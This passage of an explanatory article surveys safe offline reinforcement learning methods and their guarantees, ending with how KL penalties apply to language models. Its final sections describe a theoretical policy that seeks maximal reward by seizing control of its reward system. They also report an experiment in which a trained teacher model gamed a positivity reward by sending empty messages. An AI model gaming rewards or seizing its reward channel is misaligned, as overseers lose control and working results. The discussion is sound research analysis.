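With continuous actions, they added TD3+BC and BEAR, which keep the learned policy close to the data.

Safe-Support Q-Learning reached the maximum return with both behaviour policies when the cart could only move left or right, while most of the other methods failed or were unstable. It also learned reliably with continuous forces when the behaviour policy was the network that imitated the PID controller. BCQ and TD3+BC reached similar returns in that setting, but their Q-values matched the actual returns less closely.

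Safe-Support Q-Learning earned low returns when forces were continuous and the behaviour policy was fitted to the log. Its Q-values also no longer matched the returns. Lim and colleagues attribute both problems, which occurred with every form of Gaussian policy they used, to an inaccurate estimate of the behaviour policy. Some rival methods did better by extrapolating beyond the data, which this method is designed not to do. The result matters most to an engineer who has only a log, because real machines usually have continuous actions.

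Lim and colleagues compared safety by saving each policy every 100 training episodes and grouping the saved policies by return. In most groups, their method's policies had a smaller maximum tilt than the others, and in every setting they had the smallest in the group with the highest return. The share of their runs that exceeded 9 degrees was also usually lower, but it was not always zero, so a learner trained on safe data can still produce a policy that leaves the safe set.

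CartPole is also an easy problem for combining reward and safety, because keeping the pole upright achieves both. It doesn't test what happens when a faster or higher-reward action is also more dangerous.

### How smoothing changes the support

If the learner uses b itself, π* has the same support as b. The formula multiplies b(a) by a positive number, so any action with zero probability under b also has zero probability under π*, however wrong the Q-values are. The earlier proof then applies, and the improved policy is as safe as b.

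However, Lim and colleagues use the smoothed policy mentioned earlier:

b_η(a) = (1 − η) b(a) + η / (number of actions).

Because b_η also replaces b in the formula for the final policy, that policy gives every action some probability.

Suppose there are two actions, one safe and one unsafe, and b always takes the safe one. With η at 0.05, b_η takes the unsafe action with probability 0.025. If both actions have the same Q-value, the final policy also takes the unsafe one 2.5 per cent of the time. If the Q-function overestimates the unsafe action so that its value is 2λ higher, the probability is

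0.025e² / (0.025e² + 0.975) ≈ 16 per cent.

At that rate, the probability of at least one unsafe action in ten steps is about 82 per cent. To reduce the unsafe action's probability to one in a thousand, its Q-value would have to be 3.2λ *below* the safe action's. The learner cannot learn this from the data, because b never takes the unsafe action.

We can calculate the effect on the platform robot exactly. Suppose the robot is in the edge lane with ten squares left, and can only drive ahead for one second or turn into the drop. The behaviour policy always drives ahead, so the value of turning stays at its initial zero. With η at 0.05, λ at 5 and no discounting, the learned policy takes the robot over the edge in about 51 per cent of runs, compared with 99.9 per cent when λ is 1.

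The smoothing also distorts the values of safe actions. In the example with λ at 5, the Q-value of driving ahead from the first square is about −8.2, although the drive takes ten seconds. The target includes some probability of turning into the drop, and the learner still assigns no penalty to that turn.

The log-sum-exp target doesn't need smoothing. An action with b(a) = 0 adds nothing to the sum, so the formula still works, and the uniqueness proof also holds if π is restricted to the support of b. Without smoothing (η = 0), the robot never turns into the drop, and its Q-value is exactly −10. Lim and colleagues don't report the η or λ used in their experiments, so we can't calculate how much probability their final policies assigned to unsafe actions.

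Removing the smoothing is enough only when b gives some actions exactly zero probability, as hand-written rules and truncated distributions do. A neural network policy fitted to logged data usually gives every action some probability, so the learner has to impose the support another way.

### Hard support constraints

Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which Fujimoto, Meger and Precup introduced in 2019, restricts the learner to actions drawn from a model of the data. For each decision, it works as follows:

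1. A generative model fitted to the logged actions proposes several candidates for the current state.
2. A second network adjusts each candidate slightly to increase its value.
3. The policy takes the candidate with the highest Q-value.

The learner uses the same kind of search when it calculates its targets. Unlike with a KL penalty, an action's frequency in the log does not affect its score, although a rare action may not appear among the candidates.

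Sampling more candidates allows more reward but also increases leakage. Suppose the model is the car's Gaussian with mean −2 and standard deviation 1, which proposes a forbidden acceleration 2.3 per cent of the time. With ten candidates, at least one is forbidden in about 21 per cent of decisions. If the Q-function overvalues acceleration, the policy takes a forbidden action every time one appears. The small adjustments in the second step can also move an allowed candidate past the limit.

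Supported policy optimisation, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2022, starts from a constraint that allows any action whose density under the behaviour policy exceeds a threshold and treats all such actions as equally acceptable. In practice, the algorithm adds the logarithm of the estimated density to the objective, so a high enough Q-value can still outweigh a low density.

Even a strictly enforced density threshold may not match the allowed range. The density of the car's Gaussian depends only on the distance from the mean, so a threshold that excludes every positive acceleration but keeps coasting permits only accelerations from −4 to 0 m/s². This excludes full braking, which is always allowed.

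Another approach lets the learner act in the *latent space* of a generative model. The model converts a state and a random input into an action similar to those in the data. Zhou, Bajracharya and Held (2020) had the learner choose this input instead of drawing it at random, so the model still produces every action. If the inputs stay in the range used in training, most of the actions should be close to logged ones.

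A few unusual inputs can still be dangerous. In the earlier example of two swerves, only 0.8 per cent of random inputs to a flow model led to the obstacle. But a learner that chooses its input can pick one of that 0.8 per cent every time, and it will if driving straight ahead has the highest estimated value. This may happen when the log contains no collisions.

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) therefore combines a generative model of this kind with a learned hazard value. It also describes an earlier method, LSPC, that adds safety constraints to the latent space. These methods need information about danger beyond how closely an action resembles the data.

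### When "safe" means no worse than the baseline

In safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), "safe" means that, with high probability, the new policy's expected return is not much lower than that of the baseline policy that produced the log (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019). This protects a company from replacing a good policy with a worse one, but it does not ensure that the new policy avoids dangerous states.

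The algorithm counts how often the log contains each action in each state. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. It gives the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the threshold.

For example, suppose the baseline chooses three actions with probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the log contains them 70, 25 and 5 times. With a threshold of 20, the third action keeps its probability of 0.05, and the better of the first two gets the remaining 0.95. A more cautious variant can lower the third action's probability but not raise it.

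If the baseline produced the whole log, SPIBB also keeps the new policy within the baseline's support. An action the baseline never takes has a count of zero, so its probability stays at zero. If the baseline is certain to stay in the safe set, the new policy is too, as long as the engineer knows the baseline's exact probabilities. If the engineer has to estimate them with a neural network, the new policy can copy that network's leakage.

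With a risky baseline, however, SPIBB can increase the risk. In the earlier example, a delivery company's drivers took a shortcut in half of their runs and crashed on one shortcut in ten. If the shortcut saves an hour and the company counts a crash as a loss of five hours, the shortcut gains half an hour on average, so with enough data SPIBB will always take it. This doubles the crash rate from 5 to 10 per cent, but it is still a safe improvement in SPIBB's sense because the return is higher.

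### Safe Flow Q-Learning

If the log contains unsafe states, a learner can use them to estimate which actions lead to danger. Tayal and colleagues do this in Safe Flow Q-Learning, which builds on *Flow Q-Learning* (2025), a method without safety limits that Park, Li and Levine tested on 73 tasks.

The learner estimates reward and safety separately. Let ℓ(s) be positive in unsafe states and negative in safe ones. The target for the safety value of a logged action is

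max{ ℓ(s), γV(s′) },

where V(s′) estimates the safety value of the best logged actions in the next state. Taking the maximum carries a future violation back to earlier states, as in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. An ordinary sum of costs would let the learner trade a few violations for a high reward.

Tayal and colleagues then fit a flow-matching model to the logged actions and train a second network to produce an action in one step. If the safety value predicts a violation, the update only moves the action towards safety; otherwise, it moves the action towards higher estimated reward. In both cases, a squared-distance penalty pulls the action towards the flow model's action. The penalty is soft, so a large enough estimated gain in reward or safety can still move the action outside the support.

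Safe Flow Q-Learning was compared with other methods on a boat that must avoid two obstacles in a river with a current, and on five simulated robots with speed limits. The boat had no violations from 500 starting positions. By the earlier rule for clean runs, this supports an upper bound of about 0.6 per cent on the share of unsafe starting positions. Two other methods based on generative models needed 16 candidate actions per decision to be similarly safe. Safe Flow Q-Learning needed one and chose actions about 2.5 times as fast, although it took longer to train.

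On the five robots, Tayal and colleagues report the fewest violations of any method and the highest reward among methods with similarly few violations. In the first version of the paper, they also calibrated the safety value with the procedure criticised earlier. The abstract of the conference version no longer mentions this calibration.

The boat's training data were far from safe. Tayal and colleagues started 2,500 runs at random positions and chose the controls at random. About 6 per cent of the map lies inside an obstacle, so many runs were unsafe from the first step.

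A safe dataset would make the safety value much less useful. Every ℓ(s) in it is negative, so the values that solve the target equation are also negative, and the learner classifies every logged action as safe. The network might predict a violation by extrapolating from shrinking margins, but the data would contain no violations to check that prediction against. Safe Flow Q-Learning is therefore better suited to logs that contain failures than to the safe datasets of Lim and colleagues.

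### Epigraph-Guided Flow Matching

The same researchers also propose a method that estimates how much reward is compatible with safety. In *EpiFlow* (2026), Tayal, Tayal and Prakash give the learner a target return z along with the state. They define a value

V(s, z) = max_π min{ return − z, lowest future safety margin },

where the margin is now positive in *safe* states. V(s, z) is zero or positive only if some policy can earn at least z without ever becoming unsafe. The highest z for which this holds is the best safe return.

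For example, if the fastest route returns −8 but passes through an unsafe state, and the fastest safe route returns −11, then V(s, −9) is negative and V(s, −11) is zero. The program finds the limit of −11 by repeatedly halving the range of possible returns. It then trains the policy to choose actions with a high value at that limit, again penalizing distance from a flow model of the data.

The output of a network trained only on the step-by-step equation for V tends not to depend on z. Tayal and colleagues therefore add a penalty whenever V(s, z) exceeds either the best unconstrained return minus z or the best possible safety margin.

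Distant failures are also hard to detect. The method discounts future margins, which shrinks them but keeps their sign. In the robot tasks, an unsafe state has a margin of −1 and a safe one a margin of 25. With γ at 0.99, a failure 300 steps ahead is discounted to about −0.05, which a small estimation error could hide.

The table compares the method to BCQ with an added cost limit and to FISOR, a 2024 method that combines a safety value with a diffusion model. Returns are scaled so that 0 is the lowest return in the benchmark data and 1 is the highest. Each result is an average over 500 starting states and five training seeds. Violations per run are converted from a cost score in which 1 means ten violations.

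| Task | BCQ with cost limit: return / violations | FISOR: return / violations | EpiFlow: return / violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | 0.65 / 18.9 | 0.73 / 8.6 | 0.82 / 0 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.06 / 585 | 0.77 / 0 | 0.93 / 0 |
| Hopper | 0.72 / 198 | 0.02 / 1.6 | 0.15 / 0.5 |
| Ant | 1.00 / 74 | 0.65 / 0 | 0.81 / 0 |
| Walker2D | 0.78 / 35 | 0.09 / 2.5 | 0.10 / 1.0 |
| Swimmer | 0.58 / 291 | −0.07 / 1.0 | −0.04 / 0 |
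| Car, buttons | 0.01 / 52.7 | −0.27 / 4.4 | −0.14 / 0.7 |
| Car, reaching a goal | 0.46 / 29.8 | 0.02 / 0.2 | 0.02 / 0.1 |
| Car, pushing | 0.24 / 13.7 | 0.10 / 2.4 | 0.22 / 0.6 |

BCQ keeps its actions close to the data, but the data include unsafe behaviour. Even with an added cost limit, it had hundreds of violations per run on three tasks. EpiFlow had no violations on four of the nine tasks and at most one per run on the others, and its return matched or exceeded FISOR's on all nine.

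Staying this safe greatly reduced EpiFlow's reward on some tasks. On Walker2D, Swimmer and two of the car tasks, its return was close to or below the lowest return in the data. On another task, in which a four-legged robot runs along a corridor, EpiFlow had no violations and a return of 0.33, while a rival method averaged about one violation per run and had a return of 0.67.

Tayal and colleagues gave FISOR the same kind of flow policy to see how much the value function contributed. Its return was still lower than EpiFlow's on seven of the nine tasks, so the flow model alone doesn't explain the improvement. An earlier version, *Epigraph-Guided Flow Matching for Safe and Performant Offline Reinforcement Learning*, gave more weight to high-value logged actions and fitted a flow model to the weighted actions. That keeps the policy closer to the logged actions than the current version, which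 moves each action directly towards a higher value.

Tayal and colleagues state that the method has no formal guarantee and assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. If results are random, a log that records one result per action can't show the worst one. They attribute the remaining violations on some tasks to a lack of data near the safety boundary.

They also varied the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy near the logged behaviour. On HalfCheetah, raising it from 0.1 to 1 increased violations from none to about 0.4 per run, and raising it to 10 increased them to about 0.5. The return hardly changed. A stronger penalty makes the policy safer only if the logged behaviour is safe.

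## How the behaviour policy limits later reward

Suppose the platform robot's behaviour policy uses the middle and wall lanes but never enters the edge lane. No policy within its support can deliver a box in less than 20 seconds, although a route through the edge lane takes 11. A better algorithm or a longer log would not help, because the later policy can use only the lanes that the behaviour policy uses.

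The behaviour policy also limits reward inside that region. If it rarely takes a good action, a KL penalty discourages the learner from taking that action more often. If a good route needs several rare actions in a row, the log may contain no example of it. These problems need different remedies, because a smaller penalty doesn't help a robot whose data never include the edge lane, and more data doesn't reduce the penalty.

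### The region it covers

Yun and colleagues prove a version of the region limit for backup sets. In the ideal case, their method finds the best policy among those that the backup policy can certify as safe. That policy is also the best of all safe policies if the certified policies include an optimal safe policy.

A region can therefore leave out many safe states without losing reward. The platform robot loses nothing if its behaviour policy avoids the wall lane, but avoiding the edge lane loses it nine seconds. On the slippery lake, avoiding every risk confines the player to the top row, so it loses all the reward.

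The behaviour policy must also take the right actions in the states it reaches. If it sometimes enters the edge lane but always shifts straight back, its support includes the lane's states but not the action of driving along the lane, so the fastest delivery still takes 20 seconds.

### The cost of rare actions

A KL penalty can reduce reward even if the best route lies entirely within the behaviour policy's support, but this loss has a simple upper bound.

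Let J(π) be the expected discounted return of a policy π, and let K(π) be the expected discounted sum of its KL divergences from the behaviour policy b. The learner looks for the policy π_λ that maximises J(π) − λK(π). Let π_s be the best policy within the support of b, and let p be the smallest probability that b gives to any action π_s takes.

1. Since π_λ has the highest penalised return, J(π_λ) − λK(π_λ) ≥ J(π_s) − λK(π_s).
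2. Rearranging gives J(π_s) − J(π_λ) ≤ λK(π_s) − λK(π_λ). A KL divergence is never negative, so the loss is at most λK(π_s).
3. With finitely many states and actions, π_s can be deterministic. If it takes action a in state s, its divergence from b there is ln(1/b(a|s)), which is at most ln(1/p).
4. The discount weights 1, γ, γ², … sum to 1/(1−γ). The loss is therefore at most

λ ln(1/p) / (1−γ).

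With λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 14 if p is 0.25 and about 46 if p is 0.01. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100, so a bound of 46 is nearly half the maximum.

Bounds of this kind are common in the theory of penalised learning. *Finding the Near Optimal Policy via Adaptive Reduced Regularization in MDPs* (2020) gives one for penalties in general, with a constant in place of ln(1/p). For a run of H steps without discounting, H replaces 1/(1−γ). *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) derives the undiscounted bound λH ln A for a reference policy that chooses each of A actions with equal probability.

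*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) also covers unequal probabilities, but it takes p over every feasible action. That would make the bound useless for a cautious behaviour policy, which gives dangerous actions zero or near-zero probability. In the derivation above, p needs to cover only the actions that π_s takes.

Even that version can be too pessimistic, because it treats every step as needing the rarest action. Suppose π_s needs an action of probability 0.01 on one step in ten and actions of probability 0.9 on the rest. The average of ln(1/b) is then about 0.56, and the bound falls from 46 to about 5.6.

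The actual loss also depends on how much better the rare action is. Suppose the robot faces the same choice between two actions at every step, and one of them earns g more than the other. With the same λ and γ, the formula for the KL-penalised policy gives the following losses:

| Extra reward g per step | Loss if b takes the better action 1% of the time | Loss if b takes it 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|
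| 0.1 | 9.7 | 5.2 |
| 0.35 | 26 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.01 |

The penalty hardly matters when the better action's advantage is much larger than λ ln(1/p), which is 0.46 for an action of probability 0.01. It reduces reward most when the advantage is moderate. A behaviour policy that takes the better action a quarter of the time avoids most of this loss.

Reducing λ lowers the bound proportionally, but it is guaranteed not to add risk only if the policy in the penalty assigns zero probability to every unsafe action.

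### Five rare actions in a row

The bound assumes that the Q-values are exact, but a learner must estimate them from data. Suppose the best route needs five particular actions, and the behaviour policy takes each one time in ten. Only one run in 100,000 will then include all five. The engineer needs about 300,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of logging at least one such run.

The learner may not need a single run that contains all five needed actions. If every run reaches all five decisions whatever the policy chooses, a hundred runs contain about ten examples of each needed action, and Q-learning can combine them. But if a wrong choice ends the run, a run contains the fifth needed action only when the first four choices were also right.

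Offline learning theory expresses this difference as a *coverage condition*. As before, d_π(s, a) is the share of time that policy π spends taking action a in state s, with later steps discounted. The coverage coefficient is

C = max d_π(s, a) / d_b(s, a),

where the maximum runs over all the states and actions that π uses. It is 1 if the two policies behave identically and infinite if π does something that b never does. The number of samples needed to match the return of π typically grows in proportion to C. In the example, C is about 10 if the run always reaches all five decisions, and about 100,000 if a wrong choice ends it.

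Early results in this theory often required a finite coefficient for every policy the learner might consider. A behaviour policy that stays in a safe set cannot meet this requirement, because the coefficient is infinite for any policy that leaves the set. Later results for pessimistic algorithms, which give low values to actions with little data, require good coverage only of the comparison policy. Safe data can therefore provide a guarantee relative to the best policy within the data's support, but not relative to the best policy overall.

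The data can be insufficient even when the KL penalty is small. If b always makes the right choice outside the five decisions, the penalty for the best route is at most λ ln 100,000, or about 1.2 when λ is 0.1. The amount of data needed grows with the coverage coefficient, but the penalty grows only with its logarithm. Raising the probability of each needed action from 0.1 to 0.25 would make the complete route about 98 times as frequent.

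### Evidence from better backup policies and datasets

Yun and colleagues provide the clearest test of the region limit. They trained policies with the same algorithm and settings but different backup policies, one designed by hand and one learned.

In the first task, a simulated vehicle had to follow a path that wove 2.5 metres to either side, but was allowed to move only 1.8 metres from the centre of its lane. In the second, a quadrotor had to fly a vertical loop whose top was half a metre above a ceiling. For each backup policy, the researchers trained ten task policies and tested each in 1,000 runs.

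| Measure | Hand-designed backup | Learned backup |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle: share of tested states in the backup set | 23% | 33% |
| Vehicle: sideways error | 0.97 m | 0.53 m |
| Quadrotor: share of tested states in the backup set | 60% | 84% |
| Quadrotor: the same share close to the ceiling | 35.5% | 69.3% |
| Quadrotor: position error | 1.34 m | 0.59 m |
| Safe runs in both tasks | 100% | 100% |

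Some of the sideways error is unavoidable because the path leaves the lane. A vehicle that followed the path perfectly up to the limit and then drove along the limit would still have an error of about 0.35 metres, so the learned backup removed most of the avoidable error. The vehicle's error in tracking its target speed was higher, at 0.80 m/s instead of 0.43 m/s, but the reward gave much less weight to speed than to position.

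Both sets grew by a factor of about 1.4. In the quadrotor task, the share of recoverable states near the ceiling, which the loop requires, almost doubled. Where a set grows therefore matters for reward, as well as how much it grows. These tests used no KL penalty, so rare actions cannot explain the improvement.

A perfect safety record is weak evidence of how much reward a method gives up. A rival method using a barrier function built from polynomials was safe in every vehicle run, but its sideways error was 1.75 metres.

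Yun and colleagues also tested their best quadrotor policy without the layer that projects actions into the allowed set, and it crossed the ceiling in every run. They then added the layer to a policy that had trained without it. This policy was safe in every run, but its position error was about 0.9 metres, compared with 0.5 for the policy trained with the layer. Both policies had the same region available, so the difference comes from how the learner used that region.

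In 2022, Schweighofer and colleagues compared offline algorithms on fixed datasets that differed in average return and in the variety of states and actions. Ordinary deep Q-learning methods needed varied data. Algorithms that stay close to the data did well if either the average return or the variety was high. Although the comparison wasn't about safety, it supports the claim by Lim and colleagues that a behaviour policy can be far from optimal as long as it explores enough.

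Lim and colleagues' CartPole results are weaker evidence. With continuous forces, their algorithm did worse with the policy fitted to a log than with the imitated controller, but only one of the two settings let the learner collect new data.

### Training the backup policy

The quadrotor and vehicle results suggest improving the backup policy before working further on the learner. In Yun and colleagues' method, the backup policy earns a reward of 1 when it first reaches the small certified set safely and nothing if it fails. The reward shrinks with each step. The vehicle's discount factor is 0.92, so arriving after 10 steps earns 0.43 and arriving after 20 earns 0.19. The policy therefore learns to arrive quickly, so it can reach the set within the time limit from more states.

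Training starts from states near the certified set and moves outwards as the policy succeeds more often. This training took 14 minutes for the vehicle and 40 minutes for the quadrotor. Training their task policies took about 4 and 13 hours, respectively.

A badly trained backup policy makes the set smaller but not unsafe. A good policy with enough time to reach the certified set can recover almost all of the largest control-invariant set. When Yun and colleagues trained the vehicle's backup policy with a time limit of three seconds instead of one, its set covered 98 per cent of the largest one, as computed by Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, though they compared them at only one speed.

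This method can let its backup policy fail during training because the training happens in simulation. Rabiee and Safari instead use existing backup policies to protect the system while it learns an additional one. They report that this enlarged the safe set without any safety violations, but they demonstrate it only on an inverted pendulum.

Enlarging the safe set does not change the existing data, so the engineer also has to extend the behaviour policy into the new states, give useful actions there a reasonable probability, and collect new runs.

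### Exploring with a fallback

The learner can also extend the region if a safe policy is ready to take over. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) proposes SOOPER, an algorithm that works this way. It starts with a cautious policy, the *prior*, which may come from a simulator or logged data. The learner may take actions the prior never takes, so its safety doesn't depend on staying within the prior's support.

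1. Before each action, the program adds the cost incurred so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the robot takes the proposed action and then follows the prior.
2. If the total is below a fixed budget, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, the prior chooses.
3. After the run, the program uses the new data to update a model of how the robot moves.
4. The learner trains inside this model. A simulated run ends as soon as the prior would have to step in, and the learner receives a cautious estimate of what the prior would have earned from that point.

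For example, if the budget is 10 and the robot has incurred a cost of 4, it may take an action with an estimated future cost of 5 but not one with 7. As the model improves, the estimates become less pessimistic and the prior takes over less often. The learner also earns a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain, which helps the model improve faster.

Ending the simulated runs early teaches the learner to avoid relying on the prior. In two tasks, Wendl and colleagues tried a version that let the simulated runs continue, and it still incurred high costs.

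They also compared three priors, which differed in caution and initial return, in a navigation task with obstacles. A poor prior slowed learning, but the algorithm reached about the same final performance with all three and stayed within the cost limit. Under a support constraint, by contrast, the learner can never choose actions that are missing from the behaviour policy.

In another test, Wendl and colleagues halved the radius of the goal. One learner fell back on a prior trained with the larger goal, and another fell back on a simple braking rule, which keeps the robot safe but doesn't bring it closer to the goal. Both started from the same trained policy and met the cost limit, but the learner with the braking rule learned more slowly. Two other learners that started from scratch failed to learn the task within 200 runs.

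On a real remote-controlled car that had to drive around three tyres, the algorithm roughly doubled the prior's reward and stayed within the cost limit in all five repetitions.

Safety here means keeping the *expected* cost below a budget, so individual runs may still visit unsafe states. The proof that the algorithm approaches the best safe policy also relies on the strong assumption that, from every state, the prior's expected cost is no higher than the best safe policy's. For the braking car, this rules out a prior that brakes at half strength, because it would crash from states where full braking would stop the car.

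### Growing a set from successful runs

Reusing the states from successful runs can also extend the region. In learning model predictive control, which Rosolia and Borrelli published in 2018, the terminal set contains every state from earlier successful runs. If the model is exact and free of randomness, the controller can finish safely from any of these states by repeating the rest of the old run. It also adds the recorded cost of the rest of that run to the cost of its plan.

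Suppose the platform robot has finished one run straight down the middle lane in 20 seconds. It now plans three moves ahead, and each plan must end on a square from an earlier run or at the end of the platform. When it is two squares from the end, it can shift to the edge lane and finish there, which saves one second.

That run adds the last two squares of the edge lane to the terminal set. On the next run, the robot can shift when it is four squares from the end, because its plan can finish on one of the new squares. The delivery time falls from 20 seconds to 19, 17, 15, 13 and 11. Rosolia and Borrelli prove that, with an exact model and the same starting state, the cost never rises from one run to the next.

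The length of the plan limits how far the set can grow. A robot that plans only one move ahead never leaves the middle lane, because a shift to the edge lane would end on a square that no earlier run has visited.

SAVED, a later method by Thananjeyan and colleagues, extends the idea to machines without an exact model. It starts from successful but inefficient demonstrations and learns both a model of the machine and the density of states in successful runs. Each plan must end where this density is high enough, and the plan's estimated probability of breaking a constraint must stay below a limit. The set of allowed end states can still grow after every successful run, but it is an estimate, so the original guarantee no longer applies.

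### Safe regions that stay out of reach

Step-by-step growth can miss a better policy even if that policy is safe. In the earlier example of two swerves, a car can pass 2 metres to the left or right of an obstacle's centre. Suppose the car's starting policy passes on the left, but passing on the right is faster. To reach the right-hand path by small changes, the learner would have to try a path within a metre of the centre, where the car hits the obstacle.

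Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, account for this problem in their guarantee. Their algorithm samples many possible models of how the machine moves and requires each new policy to meet an expected-cost limit, with a margin, in all of them. Each run must also provide a minimum amount of new information. When no safe policy can do so, the algorithm stops exploring and chooses the policy with the highest predicted return.

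Vignola and colleagues prove that exploration stops after a finite number of runs and that the final policy is nearly optimal among a limited group of policies. A policy is in this group only if a continuous path of policies connects it to an initial safe one and every policy on the path meets the cost limit with some margin. The policy that passes on the right is not in the group if every path to it from the left-hand policy breaks the limit.

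The algorithm may still find such a policy if it is safe under all the sampled models, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. Requiring a larger safety margin can also split one group of policies into two, because the policies that connect them may only narrowly meet the limit.

The proof can require an enormous number of sampled models. Suppose a random model has a 20 per cent chance of being accurate enough for any one state variable. To have a 95 per cent chance that at least one model is accurate for every variable, you need about 1,900 models with four variables and about 29 million with ten. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer are enough in practice. In two simulated tasks, their method stayed within the cost limit throughout training, while a version that checked only the average model exceeded it in both.

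The engineer can overcome the separation by providing a safe example from the other side. For the car, this could be a second controller that passes on the right. If the behaviour policy picks one of the two controllers at random, well before the obstacle, its support includes both routes without having to explore a path between them. If unsafe states completely separate two regions, the engineer may have to start some runs in the other region.

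### Finding out which limit applies

When a learned policy earns too little reward, the cause may be the behaviour policy or the learner. The engineer can check the behaviour policy first, because most of these checks don't require training a new policy:

1. **Find the best return within the support.** With a simulator, the engineer can plan a route using only the states and actions that the behaviour policy covers. Without one, the engineer can take a known good route and check whether every step lies within the support. If even the best route within the support earns too little, the region is too small and needs widening.
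2. **Calculate the cost of the penalty.** Adding up λ ln(1/b) along the best route, with later steps discounted, gives an upper limit on the loss. If this is large, the engineer can make the needed actions more common in the behaviour policy and collect new data. Training again with a smaller λ shows whether the penalty was the problem, but the new policy needs a fresh safety test.
3. **Count the examples.** The log should contain every step of the route often enough to estimate its value. If some steps are rare, the engineer can collect more runs or start runs closer to the difficult decisions.
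4. **Test the learner.** If the first three checks find nothing wrong, the engineer can run the learner on a small version of the problem that has an exact solution.

*Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula for the last check. The learned policy's penalised return falls short of the best possible by exactly λ times the discounted sum of its KL divergences from the best penalised policy, measured in the states the learned policy visits. If this divergence averages 0.05 per step, the shortfall is 0.5 with λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. A much larger shortfall on the small problem means the learner has not found the best penalised policy.

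Comparing algorithms by their return on the same data can be misleading, because some may earn more by extrapolating beyond the data. Lim and colleagues think some rival methods did this in CartPole. A higher return is evidence of a better learner only if the policy that earned it stayed within the data's support. If the policy left the support, its higher return shows that the supported region was too small, and the policy needs its own proof or test of safety.

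## Language models trained on safe examples

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the probability the model gives each possible token. Training a model to predict text is therefore behaviour cloning, with the same loss as before. If people have vetted the text, it serves as the safe dataset.

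Developers usually improve this *base model* with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective often includes a KL penalty for differing from the base model, as in Safe-Support Q-Learning. Lim and colleagues collect all their experience with the behaviour policy, whereas a language model usually learns from answers that its latest version wrote. So the base model is the behaviour policy only at the start, and afterwards it is only the reference for the penalty.

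### What the safety proof would need

The earlier safety proof doesn't cover language models, because their output function, the softmax, never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that every finite text the generation rules permit therefore has a positive probability. The base model's support includes all of these texts, even the harmful ones, so a support constraint doesn't rule any of them out.

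Developers can shrink the support by sampling only from the most likely tokens, such as those that together make up 95 per cent of the probability. This density cut-off has the weakness described earlier. It removes unusual tokens, but a harmful text can consist entirely of likely ones, especially once the first few words have made a harmful continuation probable.

The proof also needs a control-invariant set. If a program could recognise harmful text, such a set would be easy to find, because a model that only writes can always stop. (A model that operates software can't always stop safely, for example halfway through moving a company's files.) But recognising harmful text is hard. An account of how a virus spreads between mammals may help a vaccine researcher or someone planning an attack. Its safety depends on who reads it and what they do next, neither of which is in the text so far.

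The KL penalty can also be very weak. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report by the chip company NVIDIA, gives it a weight of 0.0001. Before the algorithm rescales the rewards, a correct maths answer adds 1, while a KL divergence of 1,000 nats (the unit when it is calculated with natural logarithms) subtracts only 0.1.

### Why a limit to an imitator can fail

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that even a fairly tight KL limit can fail. The developer wants the improved policy to stay close to a trusted policy, such as the behaviour of careful people, but can only limit its divergence from an imitator that learned from those people.

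A little leakage barely affects how good an imitation looks. Suppose the imitator takes a harmful action one time in a thousand and the trusted policy never does. A policy that always takes that action has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the imitator but an infinite divergence from the trusted policy.

More data might be expected to remove such errors. Cohen and colleagues show why this may not happen, using an idealised imitator that considers every computable model of the demonstrator. Each model starts with a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so simple models count for more. Models gain weight when they predict the data well. The argument then goes as follows:

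1. Choose a simple event that has never happened in the data.
2. Take any model of the demonstrator and add an instruction to pursue near-maximal reward after that event. If this makes the program Δ bits longer, its starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
3. The event has never happened, so both programs have predicted the data equally well. The ratio of their weights is unchanged.
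4. This holds for every model. When the event happens, the imitator therefore gives at least a share 2^(−Δ) of its probability to the reward-seeking policy, whose divergence from the imitator is at most Δ ln 2.

If Δ were 100 bits, the policy's KL divergence from the base model would be at most 69 nats, however long it acted. This holds whatever the data contain, even if the demonstrators would never behave this way. More data only reduces the number of simple events that have not yet occurred, and does so extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

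The result matters only if near-maximal reward is bad, for example because an agent can get it by seizing control of the system that issues the reward. The result is also about an imitator that no computer can run, and Cohen and colleagues call this the main limitation of their negative results. A real network may generalise differently from its data.

Replacing the KL divergence with total variation distance, another common measure, would make things worse. Total variation distance limits how much the probability of any event can change. With a limit of 0.01, the improved policy could do something catastrophic in 1 per cent of runs, even if the developer could use the trusted policy itself as the reference. A finite KL divergence from the trusted policy would rule this out.

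### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a base model that was close to the state of the art at the time. One copy of Mixtral played a student, and the learner played a teacher. The learner earned a reward between 0 and 1 for each student reply, based on how positive a second program rated the reply. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens. Mixtral was also the reference for the KL divergence.

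A fixed penalty weight was hard to tune. Either the penalty had no effect once the learner found a good strategy, or the learner never found one. Cohen and colleagues therefore built the policy so that its total divergence over a conversation could not exceed a budget of 10 or 20 nats. They ran three experiments with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, and discarded one of the four because its learner had received too little reward.

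The teacher learned to leave its messages empty. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and scored 0.5, and short exchanges left room for more replies. The policy used most of its allowed divergence from the base model on the first few silences. After that, the base model also predicted silence, so continuing added almost no divergence. With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies.

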